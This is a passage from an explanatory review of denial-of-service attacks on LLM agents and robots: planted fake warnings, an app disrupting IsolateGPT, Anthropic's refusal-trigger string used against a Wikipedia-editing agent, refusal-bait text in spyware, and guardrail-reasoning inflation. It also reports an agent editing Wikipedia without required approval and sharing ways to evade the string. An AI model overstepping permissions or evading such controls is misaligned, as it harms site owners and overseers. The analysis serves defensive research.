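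Attackers can also exploit an agent's tendency to stop. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted fake risk warnings in low-trust text that agents read during 51 tasks. The official records were still in order, so the right response was to check the warning and carry on. Xiao compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the agent to put caution first. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed without the warning but not with it.

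| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution-first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks that contained no warning under both prompts, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have seen no drop in completion from the more cautious prompt. The result for GPT-5.4 is less clear, because the cautious prompt also cut its completion of tasks that contained no warning from 88% to 71%. Each figure comes from a single run per task.

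An agent can also stop in response to a warning without recognising the risk. In seven document tasks that the agent should have declined because of a legal hold, DeepSeek-v4-pro always held back when the text phrased the hold as a warning, but never when it stated the same hold as plain facts. The difference disappeared in a set of publishing tasks, so it may depend on the setting. Still, an agent that reacts to alarming language could obey a fake restriction and ignore a real one that is stated plainly.

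Xiao also tested telling agents to check a warning against official records or the underlying content, along with tags showing how far to trust each source. In 15 document tasks with fake warnings, completion rose from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100% for Gemini, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. In the publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The experiment supplied the tags, so a real system would need its own reliable way to produce them, perhaps using labels like those in FIDES.

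### Whether anyone notices

Another argument for excluding denial of service is that people notice when a system stops working. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) does include availability, and counts interrupted execution among the attacks to prevent. But it sets aside attacks that stop an agent from producing a plan, because these "would be easily detected".

That may be true when a user is watching and nothing happens, but it's less true of an agent that works overnight or finishes slowly. *OTora*'s attacker keeps the final result correct because a delay without an obvious error is hard to detect. Text on a Wikipedia page has also caused an agent to fail silently. The blank report in the earlier example wouldn't look like an outage to the agent's operator, because the agent would have finished and sent something.

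People can notice a failure without recognizing it as an attack, because the record of a policy block may look the same whether an attacker's email or an ordinary newsletter caused it. Even a correct diagnosis comes after the delay, which is too late if the attacker wanted someone to miss a deadline.

### Trying again

If the failure was temporary, the user can run the task again. This works well when the checker has crashed or a network connection has dropped, and it sometimes works when an LLM has made a poor choice, because the next run may go differently.

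Retrying doesn't work when a deterministic check has blocked the task because of data that is still present. For example, the next run reads the same email in the mailbox and fails at the same point. Deleting the email may not help either, if the agent has already stored something derived from it. Every attempt also costs money, so retrying can turn a blocked task into a denial of wallet.

Retrying is more useful when the user or agent knows what to change. FORGE returns structured feedback with a refusal, and *AuthGuard-R* gives a reason code and may ask for clarification or a newly signed mission. Tallam proposes measuring how long an operator takes to trace a disputed decision to the responsible rule. For an attack that works through data, the operator would also need to know which data item caused the block.

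### Leaving limits to other software

Designers can also argue that a different part of the system should control resource use. Tallam's architecture relies on rate limits in the network component as a partial defence. *Ring-0 by Default* gives some support to the idea that the problem is old. It describes attacks that drain an agent's tokens as denial of service on a system that lacks the limits an operating system places on its processes. On this view, developers can adapt decades-old defences and don't need a new theory of availability for agents.

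It is hard to choose what to limit. A network limit counts requests, but an attacker may need only one web page to set off a long chain of reasoning in the model. According to Tallam, the network component has no access to the agent's plan, so it can't distinguish a hard task from a wasteful one. The guardrail attacks in *From Shield to Target* are also hard to catch with a network limit, because the extra computation happens while the guardrail is producing its verdict.

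A limit on tokens or money for each task would catch more of this, and Schneider's result shows that a monitor can enforce one. But the limit has to be high enough for legitimately difficult tasks. *OTora* discusses reasoning budgets, filters for irrelevant content and monitoring during the run. It concludes that all involve trade-offs and that none fully stops an attacker who adds only a little work at a time. Once a task reaches its limit, the attacker can't raise the bill for it, but the user's task is still left unfinished.

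### Measuring the cost of the exclusion

Tallam argues that security and usefulness mostly go together, because companies won't deploy an agent they can't control. That is plausible for banks and hospitals. Tallam also proposes ways to measure when controls become excessive. One is the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to a person for approval, which should stay within a target range. Another is the false-deny rate, the share of actions the system blocks although a correct policy would allow them. Tallam hasn't measured either rate yet, because the tests cover only the core of the policy engine, with a simulated agent.

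The false-deny rate would also miss the attack on FIDES. Blocking a report that an untrusted email has influenced is the correct decision under the policy, so it wouldn't count as a false denial. An attacker could stop every report a company tried to send, and the rate would stay at zero. To detect the loss, the company would have to count how many legitimate tasks its agent finishes during such an attack.

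## An app that ends the whole task in IsolateGPT, and the ACE redesign

Li and colleagues found that one malicious app could end a whole task in IsolateGPT, even though the app ran in isolation and never touched the other apps. They then built ACE, another system that lets an LLM use third-party apps.

### How IsolateGPT separates apps

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) addresses assistants such as ChatGPT that let users install third-party apps. An app has a plain-language description, a specification of its inputs and outputs, and code. If one LLM reads every app's description and output in a shared conversation, text from one app can change how the LLM treats another.

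IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, LLM and memory. Apps can exchange messages only through a central hub, which requires fixed formats and needs the user's permission to pass messages on. IsolateGPT also limits each process's processor time, memory and file sizes.

Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with two ride-hailing apps, one of which carried an instruction to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The instruction worked on a version of the system without isolation but failed on IsolateGPT, where it affected only the malicious app's own LLM. They also ran 1,598 benchmark attacks that tried to misuse apps or steal data, not to stop the task. Without isolation, 20.2% of these succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, each with a warning, so their success depended on the user's answer.

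Wu and colleagues describe the part of the hub that passes messages as ordinary code, which text from an app can't persuade. Li and colleagues tested the public implementation and describe an LLM there as well, called the execution manager. By their account, a request goes through these steps:

1. A planning LLM reads the request and the descriptions of the installed apps, then drafts a plan.
2. The hub discards the details of the plan and keeps only the list of relevant apps.
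3. The execution manager picks an app from the list, and the app runs in isolation.
4. The app's output enters the execution manager's prompt, and the execution manager either picks another app or ends the task.

Isolation keeps an app's code away from the other apps, but its output still reaches the LLM that decides whether those apps run.

### The fare-comparison attack

In Li and colleagues' example, a user wants the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue and has two apps that can calculate it. QuickRide belongs to the attacker, and MetroHail is honest. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names, but the rest of the example fits these roles.)

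The execution manager calls QuickRide first to get a fare, but QuickRide returns a false warning that criminals are using all fare-calculating tools. The execution manager then ends the task without calling MetroHail and tells the user that the tools have a technical error. Li and colleagues call this attack Execution Flow Disruption.

Like the fake risk warnings in Xiao's experiments, the warning makes a claim that would justify stopping if it were true. It contains no command. Because the claim covers all fare calculators, it also discredits an app that QuickRide cannot access.

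Li and colleagues argue that IsolateGPT should have returned MetroHail's fare and told the user that QuickRide had malfunctioned. The vague error message gives the user no reason to remove QuickRide, so the next attempt could fail the same way.

The order of the calls probably matters, because if MetroHail had gone first, its fare would already have been in the prompt. The fare could still have been misreported, though. In a related attack, QuickRide's output made the execution manager report a higher fare for MetroHail than the correct one it had already received.

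The evidence for the disruption attack is a single worked example, with no success rate over repeated runs. Wu and colleagues note that attacks on their system can fail in some runs because LLM output varies, and another model might have ignored the warning. Still, the example shows that nothing in the tested implementation prevents the attack if the model treats the warning as true.

The attack also seems to be one that IsolateGPT was meant to prevent. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that stay inside one app, but they aim to stop a malicious app from influencing how other apps run. Keeping MetroHail from running is such an influence, although they don't list availability as a goal.

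### ACE's three phases

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. In the abstract phase, an LLM receives the user's request and, optionally, a trusted description of the setting, but no information about the installed apps. It defines the tools it would need, called abstract apps, and gives each a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. It then writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that calls them. For a request to email a file, the abstract apps might be a file reader and an email sender, and the program would pass the reader's output to the sender.

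In the concrete phase, ACE looks for an installed app to fill each role. It first uses a similarity score to remove irrelevant apps. Another LLM then considers each remaining pair of abstract and installed apps separately, so one app's description can't affect how the LLM judges another app. If a pair matches, the LLM writes code to convert the inputs and outputs. ACE also checks the completed plan against an information-flow policy before anything runs. For example, it would reject a plan that sends bank details to an email app that isn't cleared for financial data.

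In the execution phase, the program and the apps run in separate containers. A trusted component called the orchestrator passes data between them and checks that each output has the right type.

When Li and colleagues tried the fare attack on ACE, the plan called both apps and inserted their results into a fixed sentence. QuickRide's warning failed the type check, so the user saw a type error for QuickRide and a fare of 51.4 for MetroHail. No LLM read the warning, so it couldn't persuade one to end the task. Even if the warning had passed the type check, the plan would still have called MetroHail.

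The wording of the request helped ACE in its test, because the user named both apps and the plan contained a separate call for each. The request in the main IsolateGPT example named neither app. ACE assigns exactly one installed app to each abstract app, so a plan with a single generic fare calculator could have used QuickRide alone and returned only an error. An earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper includes a function that retrieves every installed app suited to a role. A plan could use it to try them all, but only if the planning LLM had written the plan that way.

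### Security and utility results

All three attacks that Li and colleagues developed against IsolateGPT failed on ACE with every LLM they used. They also ran InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which text injected into an app's output is meant to make the agent call an attacker's app, and ACE never did so. In 2,000 trials on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, ACE called an attacker's app three times. Li and colleagues don't count these as security failures, because the app suited the user's request and the injection played no part in the choice.

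The fare comparison is the only experiment in the paper designed to test whether an attacker can stop a task.

The next table shows how often ACE used the expected app on InjecAgent. The overall score requires a correct match and a run without errors. It doesn't require a correct answer, because the benchmark's apps are simple simulations.

| LLM used for planning | Matched the expected app | Ran without error, if matched | Overall |
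|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with o3-mini for matching | 86.1% | 99.2% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 99.1% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.6% | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 87.9% | 68.5% | 60.2% |

Claude lost most of its tasks at the matching stage, while Qwen lost most during execution. The earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper gives an example of each kind of failure. In one, a user asked ACE to find a future flight. The planning LLM invented a tool for finding flights, but the installed app searched existing reservations, so the matching LLM rejected the app and the plan couldn't run. In the other, ACE found the right Dropbox app, but its conversion code looked for the file size in the wrong place and crashed. Both failures occurred without an attacker. The flight example shows a drawback of planning without knowledge of the installed apps, since an LLM given information about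 the reservation app would probably have interpreted the request correctly.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a set of multi-step tasks that checks the final result. With GPT-4.1, ACE got 95% of tasks right when they needed one typing tool, 80% when it had to choose among 26 tools, and 85.7% on questions about a database. Wu and colleagues reported 100%, 100% and 95% for IsolateGPT on the same three sets, using an older GPT-4 model. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that ACE's protection makes it fail some ordinary tasks.

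Li and colleagues also report that ACE is faster, averaging 11.7 seconds per single-tool task versus 39.2 for IsolateGPT. Most of that difference may come from the models, because Wu and colleagues' system took 32.0 seconds on these tasks even without isolation. ACE's cost depends heavily on the number of apps, since the matching LLM may have to judge every pair. With GPT-4.1, the average request cost $0.01 with one tool installed and $0.27 with 26.

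### Testing the availability claim

Li and colleagues define an availability attack as one that makes a request fail even though the system has suitable resources to complete it. Their comparison table lists ACE as protecting availability during execution, even when the attacker controls an app's description and specification as well as its output. The table does not list IsolateGPT as protecting availability, even when the descriptions can be trusted.

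The table also includes f-Secure, a defence whose planner uses only trusted inputs while a separate component processes untrusted data by fixed rules. The table lists it as protecting availability only when app descriptions and specifications are trustworthy. Li and colleagues' conference slides describe both f-Secure and IsolateGPT as alternating between planning and execution. Alternation alone therefore can't create the weakness. An app's output must also reach the LLM that chooses the next step. The ratings reflect what each system is designed to handle, and the paper reports no test of the fare attack on f-Secure.

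ACE's claim is convincing for attacks that use text to persuade an LLM to stop. But a malicious app can also stop a task by failing to do its job.

In ACE, the program waits at each call until the orchestrator returns a result, so an app that hangs holds it up. If the app exceeds a preset limit, such as a maximum running time, the orchestrator terminates it and reports the failure to the program. A limit on running time protects against hanging better than IsolateGPT's limit on processor time, because a waiting app uses almost no processor time. The user still has to wait until the app reaches the limit, and Li and colleagues don't give its length. If it were 30 seconds, a plan that called a hanging app five times could lose two and a half minutes, and a loop could repeat the call more often.

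An app might also return unusable data. The fare comparison survived this because neither app needed the other's result. When one step depends on another, the error affects everything that follows, so if the file reader returns nothing, the email sender has no file to send. The matching phase may have found several apps that could read the file, but Li and colleagues describe no way to switch to another after a failure. The request could then fail even though a working alternative is installed, which is a loss of availability by their own definition.

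An attacker may be able to make ACE prefer the faulty app. An accurate description is enough to get the app matched. According to the earlier version of Li and colleagues' paper, app developers declare the privileges their apps need, such as access to files or the network, and ACE favours one plan over another when its privileges are a strict subset of the other's. An attacker could therefore declare fewer privileges than an honest competitor needs. The container would limit the app to the privileges it declared, but an app needs none to return an error. Li and colleagues didn't test this attack.

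Data of the right type can also end a task early. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. The plan looks up Bob's user number and, if the result is empty, reports that no such user exists and finishes. A malicious lookup app could return an empty result, which is valid data, and the user would get a plausible answer instead of an error. Zheng and Myers identified this dependence of availability on integrity. A fixed plan limits the damage because the attacker can only steer the program down branches that the planning LLM has already written.

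If no combination of apps passes the information-flow check, ACE ends the task with an error message before any app runs, so this failure can't leave the user with a cancelled hotel booking and no replacement. An attacker would have trouble causing it when honest apps are available, because ACE can try other combinations. The user could cause it by accident, though, because ACE applies a request's sensitivity label to all the data in the plan. If the user marks a request as financial, every app in the plan needs clearance for financial data, including one that only looks up an address.

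### Whether attacks on planning are easy to detect

Li and colleagues set aside attacks on planning because, they argue, such attacks would be easy to detect. But their own fare attack on IsolateGPT ended in an error message, and a planning failure would look much the same to the user, so their reason seems to rule out the fare attack too.

The user might also take the error for an ordinary fault, since ACE with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to match the expected app in a third of the InjecAgent cases.

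In another of Li and colleagues' attacks on IsolateGPT, QuickRide's description contained an instruction for the planning LLM to leave out MetroHail. The user received QuickRide's fare, with no error or other sign that the system had excluded MetroHail. Li and colleagues classify this as an integrity attack, but it also made a legitimate app unavailable. ACE prevents it by evaluating each pair of apps separately.

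A better argument for the exclusion, at least for the abstract phase, is that the planning LLM reads nothing an app developer wrote, so a malicious app can't stop it. The matching LLM does read descriptions that an attacker may have written. A hostile description can't rule out another app, but it might make the matching LLM reason for longer, which would delay the plan and add to its cost. Even without an attack, matching with 26 tools installed took an average of 8.9 seconds with GPT-4o and 38.8 seconds with o3-mini, so a user might not find an extra half-minute suspicious.

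## Text that triggers a safety stop in Claude and in robots

QuickRide's false warning ended a task because an LLM treated it as true. Until the spring of 2026, a fixed string of text could stop Claude, Anthropic's family of LLMs, without deceiving it. Anthropic had published the string for developers to test their software, and in March 2026 a Wikipedia editor used it against an AI agent. The string no longer works, but ordinary language can have a similar effect. In a simulation, short spoken warnings halted LLM-controlled robots. Developers can't filter out such warnings without also removing real ones.

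### What the string was for

Anthropic runs classifiers that check for policy violations while Claude is answering. Like the policy checks in FIDES, these classifiers run outside the model that chooses an agent's next step, but they examine text rather than tool calls. They are always on, so an agent's developer can't disable them.

Applications often stream Claude's answer, displaying it piece by piece as the model produces it. A classifier may therefore stop the answer after the user has already seen half of it. Since the Claude 4 models, a response stopped this way ends with a code that marks it as a refusal. An early version of Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* warned that the code came with no explanation, so the application had to supply one.

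The page gave developers a harmless string that triggered a refusal, so they could test whether their software handled refusals without writing a prompt that broke Anthropic's rules. A commenter in *Blocking Claude*, an online discussion, compared the string to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design. Both exist for testing, but an antivirus program normally isolates the file and keeps running, whereas Claude stopped answering altogether.

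### How the string blocked a whole session

The string could work almost anywhere in the model's input. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists several ways for an outsider to put it there. An attacker could type it into a form, add it to a wiki page or support ticket that an agent would later retrieve, or get it into a log that a tool returned. One participant in a group chat could use it to stop the model for everyone.

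Agents were especially exposed because their programs send the model the whole conversation at every turn. If a tool call fetched a page containing the string, every later request would include that page, and Claude would refuse them all, even if the user changed the subject. Restarting the program wouldn't help if it reloaded the saved history. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn before continuing.

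An untrusted email in FIDES also affects every later step, but the agent can still reply to its user. After a refusal, Claude couldn't even report what had gone wrong.

Frichette calls the problem an integration risk rather than a vulnerability in Claude, since developers could have filtered the input and reset the conversation. That seems only partly right, because Anthropic's system accepted the string from any source. The commenter in *Blocking Claude* suggested that Anthropic could ignore the string in tool results and respond to it only in prompts submitted directly.

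According to Frichette, Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026. A later version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, omits the string but keeps the advice about resetting the conversation, because an ordinary refusal can block a session in the same way.

### Twelve hours of silent failures

TomWikiAssist was a Claude-based agent that wrote Wikipedia articles on subjects such as AI safety in early March 2026. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, is the chief technology officer of a financial software company. He told the news site 404 Media that Wikipedia was missing important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026).

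Volunteers flagged the writing as AI-generated on 6 March, and the agent confirmed on Wikipedia that it was an AI. It had never applied for the approval that English Wikipedia requires for bots. An editor then posted Anthropic's string on the account's talk page, writing that it was "time to test the claude killswitch", and another editor blocked the account.

The agent had a scheduled program, the runner, that worked through a list of goals and also used Gmail, GitHub and other sites. After the string appeared, every run failed. Two posts on the agent's blog, which it signs "tom", describe the search for the cause. According to *What Pausing Tells You* (tom, 2026), the goal of editing Wikipedia was suspected first, because the logs showed usage policy violations and it seemed that a policy might forbid autonomous editing. Removing the goal made no difference. The runner then stayed off for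 twelve hours, and the violations stopped.

The pause was a weak test because a program that isn't running has almost no way to violate a policy. But it ruled out the agent's other activity, and the search eventually led to the talk page.

tom, in *The Refusal String Attack*, puts the total debugging time at twelve hours and blames the way the sessions failed. They produced no error message, so they looked just like sessions that had timed out or hit a usage limit. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes the same problem from the provider's side. A refusal arrives as a successful response, and monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. In a batch of requests, a refused one is even listed as having succeeded.

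Jacobs added code that replaced the string with something harmless before the text reached Claude. Jacobs also cleared the runner's stored context, which still contained the string from earlier runs. That context probably explains why removing the Wikipedia goal had not helped.

### Conflicting accounts of whether it worked

A few days after the block, an editor asked what the agent's purpose had been, and the agent replied at length on the talk page. Someone posted the string a second time. The agent carried on and wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment. Wikipedia then removed its access to the talk page too.

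Later accounts disagree about the string's effect.

| Account | What it reports |
|---|---|
| tom, *The Refusal String Attack* | The string ended every run that fetched the talk page |
| tom, in *The Interrogation* | An editor posted the string twice, and it does not affect the agent's responses |
| clawtom (2026), in *fix(security): sanitize WebFetch/WebSearch output via PostToolUse hook* | A filter caught the string |
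| The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* | The string worked the first time and failed the second |
| Gizmodo | The killswitch did not work |

The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, gives the most convincing account. An editor searched the project's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two postings. The dates also fit, since the runner was failing within a day or so of the first posting. *The Interrogation* and Gizmodo's article are right about the second attempt, but neither mentions that the first one worked.

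The agent used its GitHub account, clawtom, to offer a filter to NanoClaw, the open-source software it ran on. A reviewer found that the first version did nothing because it returned the cleaned text under the wrong field names. NanoClaw would have ignored the cleaned text and passed the original to the model. The code that protected the agent was therefore probably the separate replacement that Jacobs had added. The agent corrected the field names the next day but put off writing tests.

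Most details of the debugging come from the agent's own posts, and an LLM can misreport its own failures. Gizmodo reports that Jacobs "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience. The code change is the only part of the story that someone outside the project checked.

### A way for websites to turn agents away

Some website owners had adopted the string before the Wikipedia incident became news. Aphyr, a blogger tired of spam written by LLMs, added it to every page of a personal site. When Aphyr asked Claude about a test page, the chat paused with a notice from the safety filters. The string worked only inside an HTML `<code>` tag, and Claude often read an older cached copy of a page, so a change could take days to take effect. One reader asked if the string would also keep Claude away from a code repository, and Aphyr thought it would.

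The owners have a reasonable case. They pay for the servers, and on Wikipedia volunteers check the articles. Blocking an account doesn't prevent the software behind it from reading pages or opening another account, and the operator may be unknown. Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule against LLM-written article text on 20 March 2026, but an agent's operator can ignore it.

In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had edited its wikis without authorisation and tried to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage of a data service (Gil, 2026, *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms*). Agents can thus threaten a website's availability, and its owner may want to disrupt the agents in return.

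Anthropic's string was a poor tool for this, even while it worked. It had no effect on OpenAI's models. An operator who knew about it could remove it with a few lines of code, as Jacobs did. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) describes a post in which the agent gave other agents ways around it. The string would therefore mainly have stopped operators who weren't trying to evade it and people who wanted Claude to summarise a page.

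A more basic objection is that anyone could use the string. Nothing in it showed who had placed it, and anyone with a Wikipedia account can edit a talk page. A shop's rival could have posted it in the shop's customer reviews, and Claude would have stopped for every customer who asked about them. Site owners would do better with a signal that only they can publish and that makes an agent leave the site without ending its other tasks.

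### Malware and documents that avoid inspection

The same behaviour helps people who don't want an LLM to examine their files. In *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, Olejnik considers an automated audit in which Claude reads a document and then chooses which checks to run. If the document contains the string, the run ends before any checks, and the record can look like a normal completion. Frichette writes that users of a shared service could stop a compliance bot from examining their sessions, and that malware has already used the technique.

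A system that accepts such a run as a completed audit has failed open. Olejnik recommends marking the document "assessment incomplete" and examining it by another method, without an LLM if necessary. Each document should also have its own session, so that one refusal can't stop a whole batch. With these measures, a refusal no longer counts as a completed audit, but somebody still has to deal with the incomplete cases, and an attacker could create many of them by adding the string to harmless documents.

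Attackers continued to embed text that triggers refusals after Anthropic disabled the string. In June 2026, *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reported spyware that began with fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text was in a code comment, which has no effect when the program runs, but an LLM inspecting the file reads the comment first and may refuse to continue before it reaches the malicious code. The trick works only on carelessly designed systems that rely on an LLM for the first check, and conventional malware detection still finds the spyware.

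In this version, the attacker needs only a subject that makes a model refuse, not a special string. Anthropic now recommends retrying refused requests on another Claude model. That would let many legitimate tasks finish, but it would also let an attacker influence which model does the work.

### An earlier attack on safeguards

Researchers had already shown that text can trigger a safeguard by mistake. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), first circulated in 2024, studied false positives, where a safeguard blocks a safe request. Most security research had looked at the opposite error, where a harmful request gets through.

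The attack starts with an openly harmful prompt that the safeguard will block. A program then replaces or deletes words, keeping changes that make the text shorter and less obviously harmful as long as it still triggers a block. The result is a string of about 30 characters that may look like nonsense. The attacker adds this string to the template that a user's software wraps around every request, for example by tampering with a configuration file.

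The strongest version of the attack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the safeguard and can calculate which changes to the text will help. It made Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model with public weights, block over 97% of safe requests when the text came at the end and 83.5% when it came at random positions. Llama Guard 3 was more vulnerable than the original Llama Guard.

Commercial models resisted the attacks better. The best attack without access to the model's internals blocked 52.7% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 15.5% of those to GPT-4o. Text optimised against Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o 0.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this resistance to better reasoning, which is plausible but untested.

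Existing defences, including random changes to the input and an added protective prompt, made the attack less successful. But with some of them, the safeguard caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones even with no attack present. Anyone who could alter a user's template could also do other damage, so this scenario is less alarming than a string that works from a public web page.

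### Robots that stop when they hear a warning

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) replaces the nonsense text with phrases a person might shout in an emergency. Many robots take spoken commands. Software turns the speech into text, which the LLM reads along with camera images and its instructions. An attacker with a cheap speaker near the robot can add a false warning to that text. The robot then stops because stopping would be right if the warning were true. Steinberg and Gal call this semantic denial of service because it depends on the meaning of the words and doesn't use up computing resources.

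The study simulated a household robot with computer-generated pictures of rooms. At each decision, the model received a picture, the conversation, its current task and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. The attacker could add only short phrases to the transcript. The 15 phrases were English and Chinese orders to stop and reports of hazards such as smoke or a spill.

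The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B, all small or fast models rather than their makers' strongest. Averaged over all models and conditions, a direct order to the robot stopped it in 33.9% of trials, while a report of a cracked beam stopped it in 1.7%. The models rarely stopped the robot for hazards that the camera should have shown. The most effective hazard report described overheating inside a motor, which no camera could confirm or rule out, and it stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials.

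Two or three different phrases triggered a stop more often than one phrase repeated. With three repetitions, Qwen stopped in 43.3% of trials and Gemini in 80.0%. With three different phrases, the rates were 90.0% and 98.3%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, although all of them come from one speaker. In their written reasoning, the models often combined the warnings into a single story, which supports this explanation. The paper describes different phrases as two to eight times as effective as repeated ones, but the advantage in these comparisons is smaller, always less than threefold.

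Some models became more vulnerable as the conversation went on. Over four turns without a defence, the stop rate rose from 28.2% to 87.0% for Qwen and from 17.6% to 78.2% for InternVL. The models' earlier replies remained in their context, and a reply that discussed a danger apparently made later stops more likely.

At least in Qwen, the weakness seems to come from a general readiness to follow instructions rather than from safety training. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of Qwen from which someone had removed much of that training, and it stopped slightly more often, in 14.5% of trials compared with 13.8%.

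### Seven prompts and their side effects

Steinberg and Gal compared a prompt that trusts the audio with six that try to prevent the attack. They recorded how often the robot stopped and how often it was disrupted in any way, including calling a person for no reason or acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. The table gives both rates for the five most effective phrases, as percentages of trials (stopped / disrupted).

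| Instruction in the prompt | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the audio (no defence) | 71 / 77 | 70 / 70 | 45 / 45 | 84 / 96 |
| Obey only registered voices | 39 / 44 | 41 / 75 | 57 / 59 | 94 / 100 |
| Check the audio against the image | 13 / 31 | 10 / 11 | 71 / 71 | 28 / 86 |
| Be cautious but don't stop | 12 / 53 | 8 / 25 | 32 / 34 | 45 / 100 |
| Verify the warning in four steps | 12 / 21 | 14 / 14 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 100 |
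| Treat all audio as unreliable | 5 / 5 | 2 / 27 | 30 / 34 | 10 / 98 |
| Require three signals in five seconds | 0 / 39 | 0 / 5 | 30 / 32 | 6 / 87 |

The instruction about registered voices did badly because the model receives only a transcript and can't tell who spoke. The software that processes the sound would have to check the voice.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that the defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. Qwen's results fit that conclusion. When told to distrust audio, Qwen rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it spent its turn acknowledging the warning and explaining that it would not act on it. However, the attack raised Qwen's disruption rate under this prompt by only 31.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the trials would have been disrupted without the attack. But the same prompt did improve Gemini's availability, cutting disruption from 77% to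 5%.

The improvement reduces safety. When the prompt told them to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. Requiring three signals has a similar drawback because a person in danger may shout only once, and it may not stop an attacker, who can easily play three phrases through a speaker.

Changing how information reaches the model looks more promising. When the operator's commands came as text and only background speech came through the microphone, stop rates were 2.2% to 3.9%, compared with 4.9% to 14.0% in the two arrangements that put both through audio. The paper's discussion makes this result harder to interpret, because it describes the text condition as an attack placed in the operator's own message. Labelling each speaker as verified or unknown more than halved the stop rate for InternVL but slightly raised it for Qwen.

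None of this involved a physical robot, and Steinberg and Gal didn't test defences outside the prompt, such as voice recognition or a separate safety circuit. They also point out that someone close enough to play a sound could often unplug the robot or block its path. The attack would be more serious if someone compromised an online transcription service, because one intruder could then stop many robots at once.

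### Filtering a string and judging a warning

A fixed string is easy to filter out because it has no other use. NanoClaw's reviewer warned that extra spaces or lookalike letters would get past an exact filter. That matters only if the altered string still triggers a refusal, so the filter needs to catch only the variants that the detector recognizes. The provider can also retire the string for everyone at once, as Anthropic did.

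A filter for warnings would have to remove words like "stop" and "emergency", and the robot would then ignore a person whose hand was caught. A false warning may be worded exactly like a real one, so an agent can tell them apart only by checking the facts. Document agents can sometimes do this with official records, which is why Xiao's agents did better when told to consult them. A robot would need a temperature sensor in the motor to check a report of overheating.

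A missed warning is also much more serious than a false stop, because it can lead to injury, while a false stop only wastes time. Voice recognition is therefore a good way to decide who may give the robot tasks, but it shouldn't determine who may stop it, since a visitor or a child might be the one in danger. A safer design would let anyone stop the robot briefly while sensors that don't depend on the LLM check for the hazard. The robot would resume if they found nothing. An attacker could still cause repeated short stops, but each would need a new sound, and the pattern would be easier to notice.

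Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 attacks and 61 defences for robots and similar systems in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, and found that the defences concentrate on checking actions and monitoring the robot as it runs. Such checks can prevent a dangerous movement, but they are unlikely to flag a robot that is standing still.

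## Guardrail models trapped in long reasoning

An attacker can also delay an agent by keeping its guardrail from finishing a check. Experiments in *From Shield to Target* (June 2026) show how text planted in a web page or file can do this.

### Why the agent waits for a verdict

A guardrail has to judge an action before the agent takes it, because nobody can reliably reverse a payment or a password leak. At each step, the guardrail reads the user's task, the agent's history and the proposed action, then writes an analysis before giving its verdict. The agent waits until the guardrail has finished.

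LLMs generate one token at a time, so a longer analysis takes more time and costs more. An attacker can exploit this without changing the guardrail's verdict. If the guardrail spends ten minutes on a harmless action and then allows it, the user still loses ten minutes and pays for the extra tokens.

As with prompt injection, the attacker in these experiments can only plant text where an agent might read it, and can't see the guardrail's instructions, change its settings or make the agent visit a particular page.

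### Text that resembles the guardrail's own work

Earlier attacks tried to make LLMs waste effort on something irrelevant, such as a hard puzzle. They barely work on guardrails, which treat a puzzle in a web page as material to inspect. The researchers tried six earlier methods on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the best lengthened its reasoning by only 20%. (They had to reconstruct two of the methods because no code was available.)

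The attack in *From Shield to Target* instead makes the guardrail do more of its usual work. Many guardrails follow a template in which they go through a list of risks, weigh the evidence for each and then decide. The planted text imitates such a template but calls for a much longer analysis, and the guardrail fills it in as if the guardrail's operator had written it. In one example, about 800 characters of planted text produced more than 50,000 characters of reasoning.

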